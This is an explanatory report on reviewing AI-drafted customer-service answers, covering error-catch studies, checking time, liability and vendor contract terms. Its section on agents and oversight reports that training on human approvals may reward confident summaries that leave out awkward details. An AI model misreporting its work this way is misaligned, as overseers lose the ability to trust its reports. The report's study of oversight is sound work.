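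People also defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also reports that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than the stronger of the two alone. Pairs tended to do worse than the stronger one when the task was to make a decision, and better when the person was more accurate than the AI. Reviewing a draft is a decision, so adding a person to an accurate system may not make it more accurate.

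Automation bias is not inevitable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying the AI's assessments. Doctors who had the AI's help wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

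### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The closest parallel to a support employee reviewing AI drafts is a doctor using them to answer patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four, yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. The sample was small and the messages were simulated, but the doctors knew far more about medicine than most support employees know about their company's products.

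A much larger experiment suggests that people often miss errors they can find only by applying rules. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required applying the rules about which emissions counted.

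At the retailer, an employee would probably notice if a draft had "13 days" and the article beside it had "30 days". A language model can also write a fluent draft that applies the ordinary return period to a refurbished machine, which has different terms, and the employee would be less likely to notice that mistake.

Review works best when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor correcting a note about their own consultation remembers what the patient said, but missing information was still harder to spot than wrong information. In a much smaller study of emergency departments, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint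 that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the error, but the least experienced did not.

The customer service trials at Alibaba measured speed, ratings and repeat contacts, but did not count how many wrong answers employees let through. In marketing research, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether 2,012 people noticed an AI steering them towards sponsored products. When the AI actively promoted the products, 22% noticed bias, rising to 40% when the products carried explicit labels. These people were acting as customers, so the results do not show how many errors reviewers catch, and a reviewer looking for problems should do better.

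### How much time does a reviewer have?

Suppose the retailer's AI writes 1,000 drafts a day and 30 of them (3%) are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 12 wrong answers reach customers each day, compared with 21 if they catch 30%.

A reviewer who must handle 300 drafts in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each, even without breaks. In that time, the reviewer must read the customer's question and the draft, check any facts, correct the text and send it. Reviewers will often have to choose between checking the policy and meeting the quota.

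Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of what extra time is worth. It treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V seconds is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If κ is 105 seconds, a figure chosen here to match the 60% catch rate, the model gives these results:

| Checking time per draft | Drafts in eight hours | Errors caught | Wrong answers sent per 1,000 drafts |
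|---|---|---|---|
| 37 seconds | 778 | 30% | 21 |
| 96 seconds | 300 | 60% | 12 |
| 192 seconds | 150 | 84% | 5 |

Doubling the checking time from 96 seconds stops seven more wrong answers but also doubles the number of employees needed. At some point, more checking takes more time than it saves. In the model, checking saves time only if the share of wrong drafts is above κ/(c − R), where R is the time to repair an error and c is the time lost if the error reaches a customer. If a repair takes two minutes and an uncaught error loses two hours, the threshold is about 1.5%. The retailer should therefore check its drafts, ideally for about 74 seconds each.

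But if the retailer counts only the 20 minutes its own staff spend on the resulting complaint, and ignores the customer's wasted time and postage, the threshold rises to almost 10%, and the retailer would save time by not checking at all. How much a company checks may therefore depend on how much of the customer's loss it expects to bear.

In the model, better AI may not reduce the number of wrong answers that get past review. If the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, the best checking time falls from 74 seconds to 31, and about 15 wrong answers per 1,000 drafts still get through. The company gets all the benefit as saved labour. Lijo has not tested this theoretical result on people, and it changes if the effort needed to find errors follows a different pattern. It is still a useful warning to a company that plans to increase its quota whenever the vendor improves the AI.

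Review can also use up the time the AI was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a system that drafts doctors' replies. Errors and unnecessary details in the drafts gave doctors more editing to do.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who almost always find nothing learn to stop looking sooner, and an employee reviewing AI drafts that are usually good has the same reason to hurry.

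Expecting errors to be rare can be enough to make a reviewer less careful. Lijo had one AI check briefs written by another, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the reviewing AI was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. People might react less strongly, but a vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy could also make employees less careful.

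A more accurate AI is usually still better for customers. Suppose a new model reduces the share of wrong drafts from 3% to 0.3%, and reviewers' catch rate drops from 60% to 30% because they are less attentive. About two wrong answers a day would reach customers, instead of 12. But the company would now pay for nearly 27 hours of review a day to catch about one error. If one of the wrong drafts concerned a machine that gives electric shocks, the reviewers would probably miss it.

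### What improves detection?

Companies can plant errors in the queue and see who catches them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to detect tired reviewers, who could then take a break or change tasks. They did not test the method on AI drafts. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find rare targets afterwards.

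Each day, the retailer could add six planted errors to each employee's 300 drafts and use software to stop those drafts from reaching customers. One day's results would mean little, but after 20 working days, an employee who had caught 72 of 120 planted errors would have a catch rate of 60%, give or take about nine percentage points. This rate is probably the most useful number a company can have about its review process, because without it the company doesn't know how many errors get through.

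Planted errors need to resemble real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI systems that review research papers, used an AI to insert contradictions into the papers. People judged 50 of these and found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. Reviewers might learn to spot such clumsy insertions without getting better at finding wrong return periods. The retailer should instead reuse errors its own AI has made. It should also avoid using the scores to punish employees, because they may reject good drafts if they fear a bad score.

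Making reviewers justify their decisions has had mixed results. Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion. These workers let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A company that mainly wants to stop wrong answers should therefore avoid making rejection more work than approval. The retailer could let employees reject a draft with one click and pass it to a colleague, or require them to select the relevant policy before approving any refund.

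A stricter method is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Earlier research suggests this reduces overreliance, but people tend to dislike it. It also removes most of the benefit of having a draft, so it makes sense only for cases such as a large refund or a safety complaint.

Many products highlight the AI's uncertainty or show its reasoning. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether this helps people check facts. They used an AI fact-checker and 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They did better when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. For the retailer, this suggests displaying the current returns policy next to the draft instead of a green badge that says "95% confident".

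Jain and colleagues also had people concentrate on the hardest cases. The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the others to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the evidence raised it to 91.3%.

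This is encouraging because people had to check only 15% of the sentences. But the figures also imply that the AI was confident and wrong about roughly 125 sentences, which no person checked. Those were more than half of the errors that remained before people received the evidence. A company that sends only doubtful cases to employees still needs another way to find confident mistakes, such as the random samples of conversations described earlier.

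The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared as people gained experience with the task, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to worsen their performance. A review screen that works in its first month may therefore need testing again later.

Beck and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for ranking in the top tenth for accuracy, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might work. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A company probably shouldn't choose reviewers by their opinions, but it could avoid giving the job only to the people most enthusiastic about the AI.

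### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can check every draft in seconds without its attention lapsing, but it still misses many errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published research papers. People confirmed 83% of the 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 papers. But when the researchers planted 90 mistakes, it found only 60% of them, and it did slightly worse on mistakes in ordinary text. The systems tested for *Beyond Imitation* also struggled to find contradictions, even though clumsy wording should have made some of them easier to notice.

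An imperfect checker can still be valuable if it catches errors the employee would miss. Suppose the AI checker finds 60% of the retailer's 30 daily errors. That leaves 12, and if the employee catches 60% of those, about five remain. But if those 12 are also harder for people to spot, and the employee catches only 31% of them, about eight remain.

Two AI systems are particularly likely to miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI systems that grade text, including essays and chatbot replies. In cases where one system, Jev, was wrong but most confident, language models from three other developers gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a second AI improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single system.

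*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A checker from another developer should therefore help somewhat, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest it may not help much.

If the checker relies on the same outdated Christmas article as the draft, no choice of model will help. The checker would need a separate source, such as a table of current policies that the commercial manager maintains.

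An AI supervisor has also failed to protect a small shop. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in 2025 the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to give them discounts. Anthropic then used better models and tools and added a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved considerably. But when The Wall Street Journal tried it, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These were early systems, and newer ones would probably do better. But a fixed rule against selling below cost would have prevented the worst of these failures.

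### Do AI agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on human review. They start from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators lose the practice they need to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent may take many steps to complete a task and ask for permission so often that the user starts approving requests without reading them. The record of what the agent has done can be too long to follow. The user also does less of the underlying work and becomes less able to judge it. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, they may reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out awkward details.

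They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They agree with a second objection, that better tools would help, but say that no screen design can prevent exhaustion after hours of approvals. A third objection is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that the training relies on human judgements that may be getting worse.

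This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers, students and self-reports. An employee can read all of a two-paragraph reply about a return, so the argument is less worrying there than for an agent that runs for hours.

The loss of skill seems a more serious problem for customer service. An employee who has only ever approved drafts may never learn the returns policy. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about Alibaba. Employees who only supervised AI might notice trouble sooner, but they could gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems and become exhausted from constantly dealing with angry people. Mixing supervision with ordinary chats avoids some of this but makes interventions slower. The retailer could have everyone spend one afternoon a week answering customers without drafts, which would also show who no longer knows the policies.

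### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote about the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. She took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An employee who takes the blame for an automated system protects the system and the company behind it instead.

In a well-known example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention people predictably develop when they watch a machine that nearly always works.

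The same thing is likely in customer service. An employee who approves 300 drafts a day will see about nine wrong ones. If the employee catches 60% of them, three or four will still go out every day under the employee's name. A manager who treats each of these as individual carelessness will keep blaming employees and may never ask why the AI keeps making the errors.

Baum and colleagues suggest a better way to investigate, by distinguishing failures in specifying an agent's limits, building them into the system, getting the agent to follow them, and inspecting the results. Only a failure of inspection might be the reviewer's fault. If the retailer never told the chatbot manager that the Christmas offer had ended, the failure happened well before the employee saw the draft. The employee would still deserve some blame for ignoring an obvious warning sign, such as a draft that promised a $4,000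 refund for a $400 machine.

A company can reduce the unfairness by measuring how many errors competent reviewers catch at the speed it demands. If they catch 60%, the company has in effect decided to send the other 40% to customers, and the manager who set the quota should answer for that decision.

### Is review worth having if it misses so much?

Another reason to have a reviewer, besides catching errors, is that the cost may discourage a company from using AI carelessly. A retailer that has to pay three or four people to check 1,000 drafts a day has a reason to fix its help pages first. A manager who must personally approve a launch may also ask harder questions than one who can leave everything to the vendor.

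Review also creates a record. If employees note which policy they checked, the retailer can later find out how an error got through. A log that records only a click is much less useful, as Farrag and Saber found with coding tools.

A reviewer also gives customers someone to appeal to. The customer with the coffee machine will want somebody to admit the mistake and pay for her postage, even if she doesn't care whether a person read the original answer. Because she has already pointed out the problem, the reviewer doesn't need to catch a rare error in a long queue, but does need time to investigate and the authority to make an exception.

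The main reply is that review can also encourage careless use. Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make people comfortable with flawed systems, because they assume somebody will catch the mistakes. Similarly, a retailer might use human review to justify launching a chatbot it would otherwise have rejected. Whether review discourages or encourages careless use probably depends on whether the company measures how many errors reviewers miss. A manager would have a reason to improve the system if they knew that 12 wrong answers a day were getting through, but not if they knew only that every draft had been approved.

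Records and appeals are strong reasons to keep people involved, even if reviewers catch few of the AI's errors. But there is a much weaker case for treating their approval as proof that an answer is correct.

### Does approval make the reviewer legally responsible?

When an employee approves an AI's wrong answer, the company is normally still responsible to the customer, just as it would be if the employee or the AI had answered alone. If anything, the approval removes the argument Aesthetify tried in Hamm, that no human had decided what the chatbot would say.

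Review may still affect the outcome of a case. If liability depends on carelessness, a company can cite a well-designed review process as evidence that it took reasonable care. A customer could cite a bad one as evidence that the company did not, for example by showing that employees had 96 seconds per draft and no access to the current policy. If liability does not depend on carelessness, as with the misleading advertising in Hamm, review helps the company only by preventing the error.

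Genuine review also changes a few of a company's regulatory duties. In the EU, it can exempt the company from labelling certain AI-written text, and it can take a decision outside the data protection rules on solely automated decisions. These rules don't transfer the company's liability to the employee who did the review.

In some regulated work, a reviewer can also face personal consequences. FINRA, for example, can discipline individual brokerage supervisors who fail to supervise properly, and the firm remains responsible too. An ordinary service employee is more likely to face a warning or dismissal than a claim from a customer.

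If the retailer hires an outside firm to review the drafts, the customer can still claim against the retailer. The retailer then has to recover what it can from the reviewing firm under their contract.

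## How do contracts divide responsibility between vendor and business?

Standard contracts leave the deploying business with most of the cost when an AI system misinforms the business's customers. The vendor usually promises at most that its product will work as documented, makes the business responsible for checking the output, and caps its own liability at a year's fees. Large companies can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small shop that signs up online normally has to accept the standard ones.

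### The contracts behind one chatbot

The retailer has a contract with its vendor, and the vendor has another with the model developer. The retailer usually has no contract with the developer, so it can bring a contract claim only against the vendor, even if the model caused the error.

Three documents, two from model developers and one from a vendor, show how similar these contracts are: the OpenAI Services Agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, and Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025). OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features, and Intercom has separate terms for AI products such as its support chatbot, Fin.

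| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Intercom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 May 2025; service terms 13 November 2026 | Online in November 2026 | 9 April 2025; AI terms undated |
| Warranty on performance | Works as documented | None | Works as documented |
| Accuracy of output | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Duty to check output | On the business | On the business | On the business |
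| Indemnity for copyright claims over output | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Indemnity for false statements | No | No | No |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost goodwill | Indirect losses, lost profits, "reliance" damages |

Suppliers revise these terms often. OpenAI's agreement has a newer version, dated December 2025, with the same cap and exclusion of indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. Intercom has renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company in September, so its terms may change too. The retailer should also check which contract it has, because Zendesk (2025), another large vendor, does not apply its usual customer agreement to businesses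 that buy through a reseller.

The contracts leave little doubt that vendors do not guarantee the accuracy of outputs. OpenAI makes its business customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy. Anthropic does not warrant that its outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". Intercom "makes no representations or warranties and provides no indemnities with respect to Output".

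Sher explains in Intercom's guide for customers that Intercom passes some of its AI suppliers' rules on to the businesses that use Fin. It does not pass on any protection for the output. Under Anthropic's standard terms, for example, the copyright indemnity protects the company that buys access to the model, which here would be the vendor. A retailer using Fin would therefore have to follow a model developer's rules without the benefit of the developer's promises.

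### What the retailer could claim for a wrong answer

A documentation warranty is a promise that the product will do what its manual describes. Suppose the manual says that the chatbot searches only published articles, but a fault makes it search deleted ones too. The retailer could claim that the vendor had broken the warranty. It would have a much weaker claim if the chatbot misread a published article, because a description of how the system writes answers is not a promise that every answer will be right.

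Even a valid claim under this warranty gets the retailer little. Under Intercom's terms, a business must report the fault within thirty days of noticing it. Intercom must then make commercially reasonable efforts to correct it. If Intercom decides this is impracticable, either side can end the subscription, and Intercom refunds the fees paid for the remaining period. The terms provide no other remedy for breach of the warranty, so the retailer could not use the warranty to recover the compensation it had paid its customers.

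Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) counts its chatbot, Fin, as available when it "can generate text responses to customer inquiries", so Fin would count as available even if it gave every customer the wrong return period.

The retailer might even owe the vendor money. Intercom classes Fin's output as the business's data. Under the main contract, the business is solely responsible for the accuracy of its data and must indemnify Intercom against third-party claims relating to it, including claims by the business's customers. The liability cap applies to neither duty. If the customer with the coffee machine sued Intercom over the sixty-day answer, Intercom could ask the retailer to pay for Intercom's defence and any compensation, without limit. As written, the indemnity applies even if Intercom's search caused the error, though a court might read it more narrowly.

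To recover anything from the vendor, the retailer also needs evidence of what went wrong. An audit right lets a business inspect its supplier's records or systems, but the standard version is narrower. OpenAI, for example, gives customers a copy of its latest independent audit reports once a year if they ask, but those audits looked at security. The retailer needs the chatbot's logs, showing which article it retrieved, which version of the model it used and what instructions it had.

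The business would also benefit from knowing when the model has changed. OpenAI promises notice of an update that materially reduces what its services can do. That promise may not cover a model that begins to answer questions it used to decline, because the model has not obviously lost any functions. Even if it did, the notice would go to the vendor rather than the business.

### Copyright cover is a different promise

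By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all offered some protection against intellectual property claims over their AI's output, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. This protection covers only intellectual property claims, though sales staff may present it as the supplier taking general responsibility for its AI.

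Suppose the retailer's marketing team buys access to a model directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and uses it to write product pages. If a page repeats a magazine's review of the coffee machine almost word for word and the magazine sues, the developer may have to defend the retailer and pay any damages. The developer has not promised to do either if the page wrongly calls the jug dishwasher-safe and it melts.

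The exceptions also matter in marketing. Both developers exclude trademark claims based on the use of output in trade, so the retailer would not be covered if an AI-made advertisement included a logo too similar to a competitor's. OpenAI also excludes output that the business has modified or combined with other companies' products. Careful reviewers routinely modify AI text, so correcting a false statement could weaken the retailer's protection against a copyright claim. Anthropic's exception is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the modification caused the claim. OpenAI gives no indemnity for synthetic voices made with its Prompt-to-Voice feature.

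Suppliers cover copyright but not accuracy, plausibly because the developer chose the training data and a copyright problem in that data is much the same for every business. But the accuracy of an answer about returns depends on each business's own policy, which the developer has never seen. This explains the developer's position better than the vendor's, since the vendor built the search that is supposed to find the right policy.

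### How typical are these terms?

The only broad figures come from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford's CodeX centre, uses TermScout's data to compare AI vendors with online software vendors generally.

| Clause | AI vendors | Software vendors generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
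| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants compliance with documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies third-party intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

Liability caps are nearly as common in contracts for ordinary software as in those for AI. Warranties differ more, because AI vendors are less than half as likely as other software vendors to promise that the product will work as documented. Without that promise, a business may have no claim to which the cap would apply.

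Mack describes the sample only as "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors", without giving its size, its dates or how TermScout chose it. If there were 100 AI contracts, chance could move the 88% by about six points either way, so the seven-point gap in vendor caps would be weak evidence of a real difference. The 25-point gap in warranties would be far too large for chance to explain, but it could arise if the sample happened to contain many young companies with poor terms. Mack also writes that AI vendors often set their caps below industry norms but gives no amounts. For the retailer, the difference between a $60,000 cap and a $600,000 cap matters more than whether a cap exists.

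A vendor's promise to comply with the law can also be narrow. In its *AI Services Addendum*, Zendesk promises to comply with applicable laws "in developing the AI Services", but that promise does not cover what a shop's chatbot tells people.

Two academic studies from 2026 found similar terms elsewhere. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service, and one researcher with experience of legal terms helped settle disagreements. None of the six suppliers gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying users. All six made users responsible for the output, although users have no information about how the model works and no control over it. Pandit and colleagues consider such terms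 potentially unfair under EU consumer law.

That law protects consumers, and the study left out business accounts. It would be relevant to the retailer mainly if the marketing manager wrote product pages with a personal ChatGPT account, which would put the company's advertising under terms written for private use.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The vendors consistently gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. Indemnities and liability caps varied more. Replit and Cursor required users to indemnify them for some claims, while Anthropic's consumer terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid. Treude finds this division of responsibility coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but less clearly adequate for agents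 that carry out many steps on their own.

Neither study covers the contracts that large companies negotiate, which are mostly confidential. A bank or an airline may have obtained promises that aren't in any published terms. On accuracy, though, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Intercom offer hardly more protection than the consumer terms.

### A $200,000 error

Suppose a retailer pays its vendor $60,000 a year, and a fault in the vendor's search leads the retailer's chatbot to tell 4,000 customers that they have 60 days to return a purchase. They send their returns too late, and the retailer owes each of them $50 for postage and other costs, or $200,000 in total. The contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees.

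The vendor therefore owes at most $60,000, and the retailer has to pay at least the other $140,000 and possibly the full $200,000. If the vendor never promised accurate answers, it may not have broken the contract. If the vendor broke a documentation warranty like Intercom's, it may only have to repair the search. If the repair failed with four months of prepaid subscription left, the retailer would get a refund of $20,000.

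The retailer must also show that its loss is direct. Lawyers usually call a loss direct if it follows naturally from the breach, and indirect if it depends on special circumstances. The cost of compensating misled customers seems to follow naturally from a faulty support chatbot. But Intercom also excludes "reliance" damages and any liability for "the results of any communications sent", which would give it further grounds to refuse to pay.

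| Situation | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| No promise broken, or the vendor repairs the fault | $0 | $200,000 |
| Refund for four unused months | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Direct loss, cap of one year's fees | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| Direct loss, cap of three years' fees | $180,000 | $20,000 |

The retailer may recover less than $60,000. Intercom bases the cap on fees for the twelve months before the claim, so a retailer that pays monthly and discovers the error three months into the contract would have a cap of $15,000. The cap also applies to everything the vendor owes under the contract, so an earlier claim for something else could use it up. Courts can sometimes refuse to enforce a cap, but few businesses would want to depend on that. In Britain, for example, some caps in a supplier's standard terms have to be reasonable.

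### Who should bear the loss?

The retailer can argue that the vendor chose the model, built the search and tested both. The vendor also sees how its product fails in hundreds of shops and can fix a fault for all of them at once, but it has less reason to do so if it bears little of the cost.

The vendor can reply that the retailer controls the help articles, the instructions and what the chatbot is for. The vendor can also object that a single fault can affect all its customers. If it supplies 300 similar shops, it earns $18 million a year from them, but a search fault that cost each shop $200,000 would produce claims of $60 million. A vendor that accepted this risk would have to charge much more. Otherwise, it might not survive the first bad failure, and the shops would then recover very little anyway.

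*AI Deliverables and Liability*, an article by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises both customers and vendors, proposes that each party bear the risks it controls. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the agreed specification and testing properly. The business would be responsible for its data and instructions, for later changes, and for using the product outside its agreed purpose. Under this approach, the retailer would pay if the old Christmas article caused the sixty-day answer, and the vendor would pay if its search retrieved a deleted article.

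This is fairer than the standard terms, which hold the business responsible for the output whatever caused the error. It is harder to apply when both parties contributed to the error. For example, the retailer may have left up a badly worded article that a better search would have ranked last. The parties could agree in advance to split such losses equally, which would be crude but cheaper than paying experts to analyze search rankings for a $200,000 claim.

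Morgan Lewis is mainly concerned with suppliers that use AI to produce work for a client, so its approach fits marketing agencies particularly well. If the retailer hires an agency to write 500 product pages, it is buying finished pages, and the agency decides how to write them. The agency should be responsible for false claims its AI invented, and the retailer for false claims that came from an incorrect manual it supplied, or for pages it published without a sign-off it had agreed to do. The retailer's chatbot is a standardised AI product, and Morgan Lewis finds that broad disclaimers remain common for such products.

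### Does the retailer have to review every answer?

Intercom tells businesses not to rely on Fin's output, or encourage others to rely on it, without independently evaluating its accuracy, including "by using human review". Companies buy Fin so that employees do not have to answer every customer. Salesforce advertises that it resolves 76% of queries on average. A shop that puts Fin on its help page is surely encouraging customers to rely on the answers, so on a literal reading it breaks this term whenever Fin replies before anyone has checked the answer.

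No business could comply with the literal version and still get what it paid for. Suppose the retailer pays $1 for each resolved conversation and has 60,000 a year. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 3,000 hours, which at $25 an hour is $75,000, more than the $60,000 the chatbot costs. An employee would also have to read each reply before the customer did, which would turn the chatbot into a drafting tool, and reviewers would still miss some errors.

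A court might accept a looser reading, in which testing the chatbot and sampling its conversations counts as evaluating its output. Sher's guide lends some support to this reading, since it asks customers to validate and test Fin before it goes live. Anthropic's wording is easier to comply with, because its customers must decide "where human review is appropriate". For its agentic features, OpenAI requires "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, suitable limits and a review of actions and communications. A retailer that sets a firm limit on refunds and reviews a weekly sample of conversations could reasonably claim to meet that requirement.

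The same contradiction is sharper in coding tools. Farrag and Saber found that Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that evaluates code changes itself and records the result as an approval.

The duty to review replies may make little difference if the vendor promises nothing about accuracy, because the retailer has no claim to lose. The duty becomes important once the business negotiates such a promise. Morgan Lewis recommends that vendors not be liable when the customer has skipped an agreed safeguard, such as human review. A retailer that obtained a warranty of accuracy but left in a duty to check every reply might therefore gain nothing from the warranty if it skipped the checks.

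The business would do better to replace that duty with one it can meet. For example, it could agree to run its 200 test questions before launch and after each change the vendor reports, and to read 2% of conversations every month. It should keep the results. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises businesses to document that they are carrying out any human checks in the contract, partly as a defence against later claims. It also recommends stating how those checks affect the vendor's liability.

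### Money-back guarantees

Several vendors offer guarantees that sound as if they fill the gap left by the contract.

| Guarantee | Main conditions | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* | A dissatisfied new customer asks within 90 days, after at least 250 paid conversations | Money spent on Fin, up to $1 million |
| Fin's success programme | A high-volume customer's resolution rate is below 65% | $1 million |
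| Fini's guarantee | Results miss targets for resolution, satisfaction and speed, over at least 100,000 interactions in 90 days | Subscription fees for the first 90 days |

All of these reduce the risk of paying for a chatbot that doesn't work. None of them depends on whether the answers were true, though a business could use Intercom's refund to leave after finding errors, because it doesn't have to give a reason. If a vendor counts a conversation as resolved when the customer asks nothing further, the sixty-day answer would count as resolved, because the customer thanked the chatbot and went to pack up her coffee machine.

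The trial period is also too short to reveal much. If one conversation in 200 contains an error, there is about a 29% chance that 250 conversations contain none. A trial that ended in November would miss any errors caused by an offer expiring at Christmas. The retailer's 60,000 conversations a year are far too few to qualify for Fini's guarantee. A business that buys Fin through Amazon's marketplace should ask whether Intercom's guarantee still applies, because the AWS listing describes all fees as non-refundable except as required by law.

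### Payment for each resolved case

Some vendors now charge only when the AI solves the customer's problem. Zendesk (2026) announced in May that it would price its AI agents solely on the outcomes it "verifiably resolves", and the AWS listing for Fin also lists a charge per outcome. This is better for the business than paying for every conversation, because the vendor earns nothing when the chatbot only frustrates customers.

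Per-resolution pricing also pays the vendor for a confident wrong answer but not for a sensible hand-off to an employee. At $1 per resolution, the vendor would have earned $4,000 for the 4,000 customers it misinformed. Refunding that money would cover 2% of the $200,000 loss.

The definition of "resolved" therefore deserves more attention than the price. The retailer could insist that a case not count as resolved if the customer comes back with the same problem within thirty days, or if a reviewer finds that the answer contradicted the policy in force. It would need access to the transcripts to check the vendor's count. With those conditions, payment per resolution gives the vendor some reason to care about accuracy, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the consequences of an error.

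### Higher caps and promises about accuracy

A business with more bargaining power can ask for a higher cap. National Law Review suggests a multiple of the annual fees, depending on how sensitive the data is and how foreseeable the harm. It also describes "supercaps" as a compromise between the ordinary cap and unlimited liability. These are higher limits for particular losses, such as data breaches or harm to third parties. The retailer would need a cap of about three and a third times its annual fees to cover the whole $200,000.

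A higher liability cap helps the business only if the vendor has also made commitments it could breach. National Law Review advises businesses to ask for a warranty that outputs will be accurate and, if possible, an indemnity for inaccurate ones. It says vendors may refuse the indemnity, and suggests that businesses use that refusal as leverage to negotiate vendor duties to detect errors or provide human checks.

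A vendor that gave an unqualified warranty of a language model's accuracy would probably breach it within a day. A measurable warranty seems more achievable. The vendor could promise that no more than 1% of answers in an agreed monthly sample will contradict the retailer's current policy, provided that policy is in the approved articles. If the vendor missed the target, it would owe a service credit (a reduction in the next bill), and the retailer could end the contract after a second miss. A 10% credit on a monthly bill of $5,000 would be only $500, so the contract would have to state separately that the vendor pays for customers' losses when its search or its changes caused the error.

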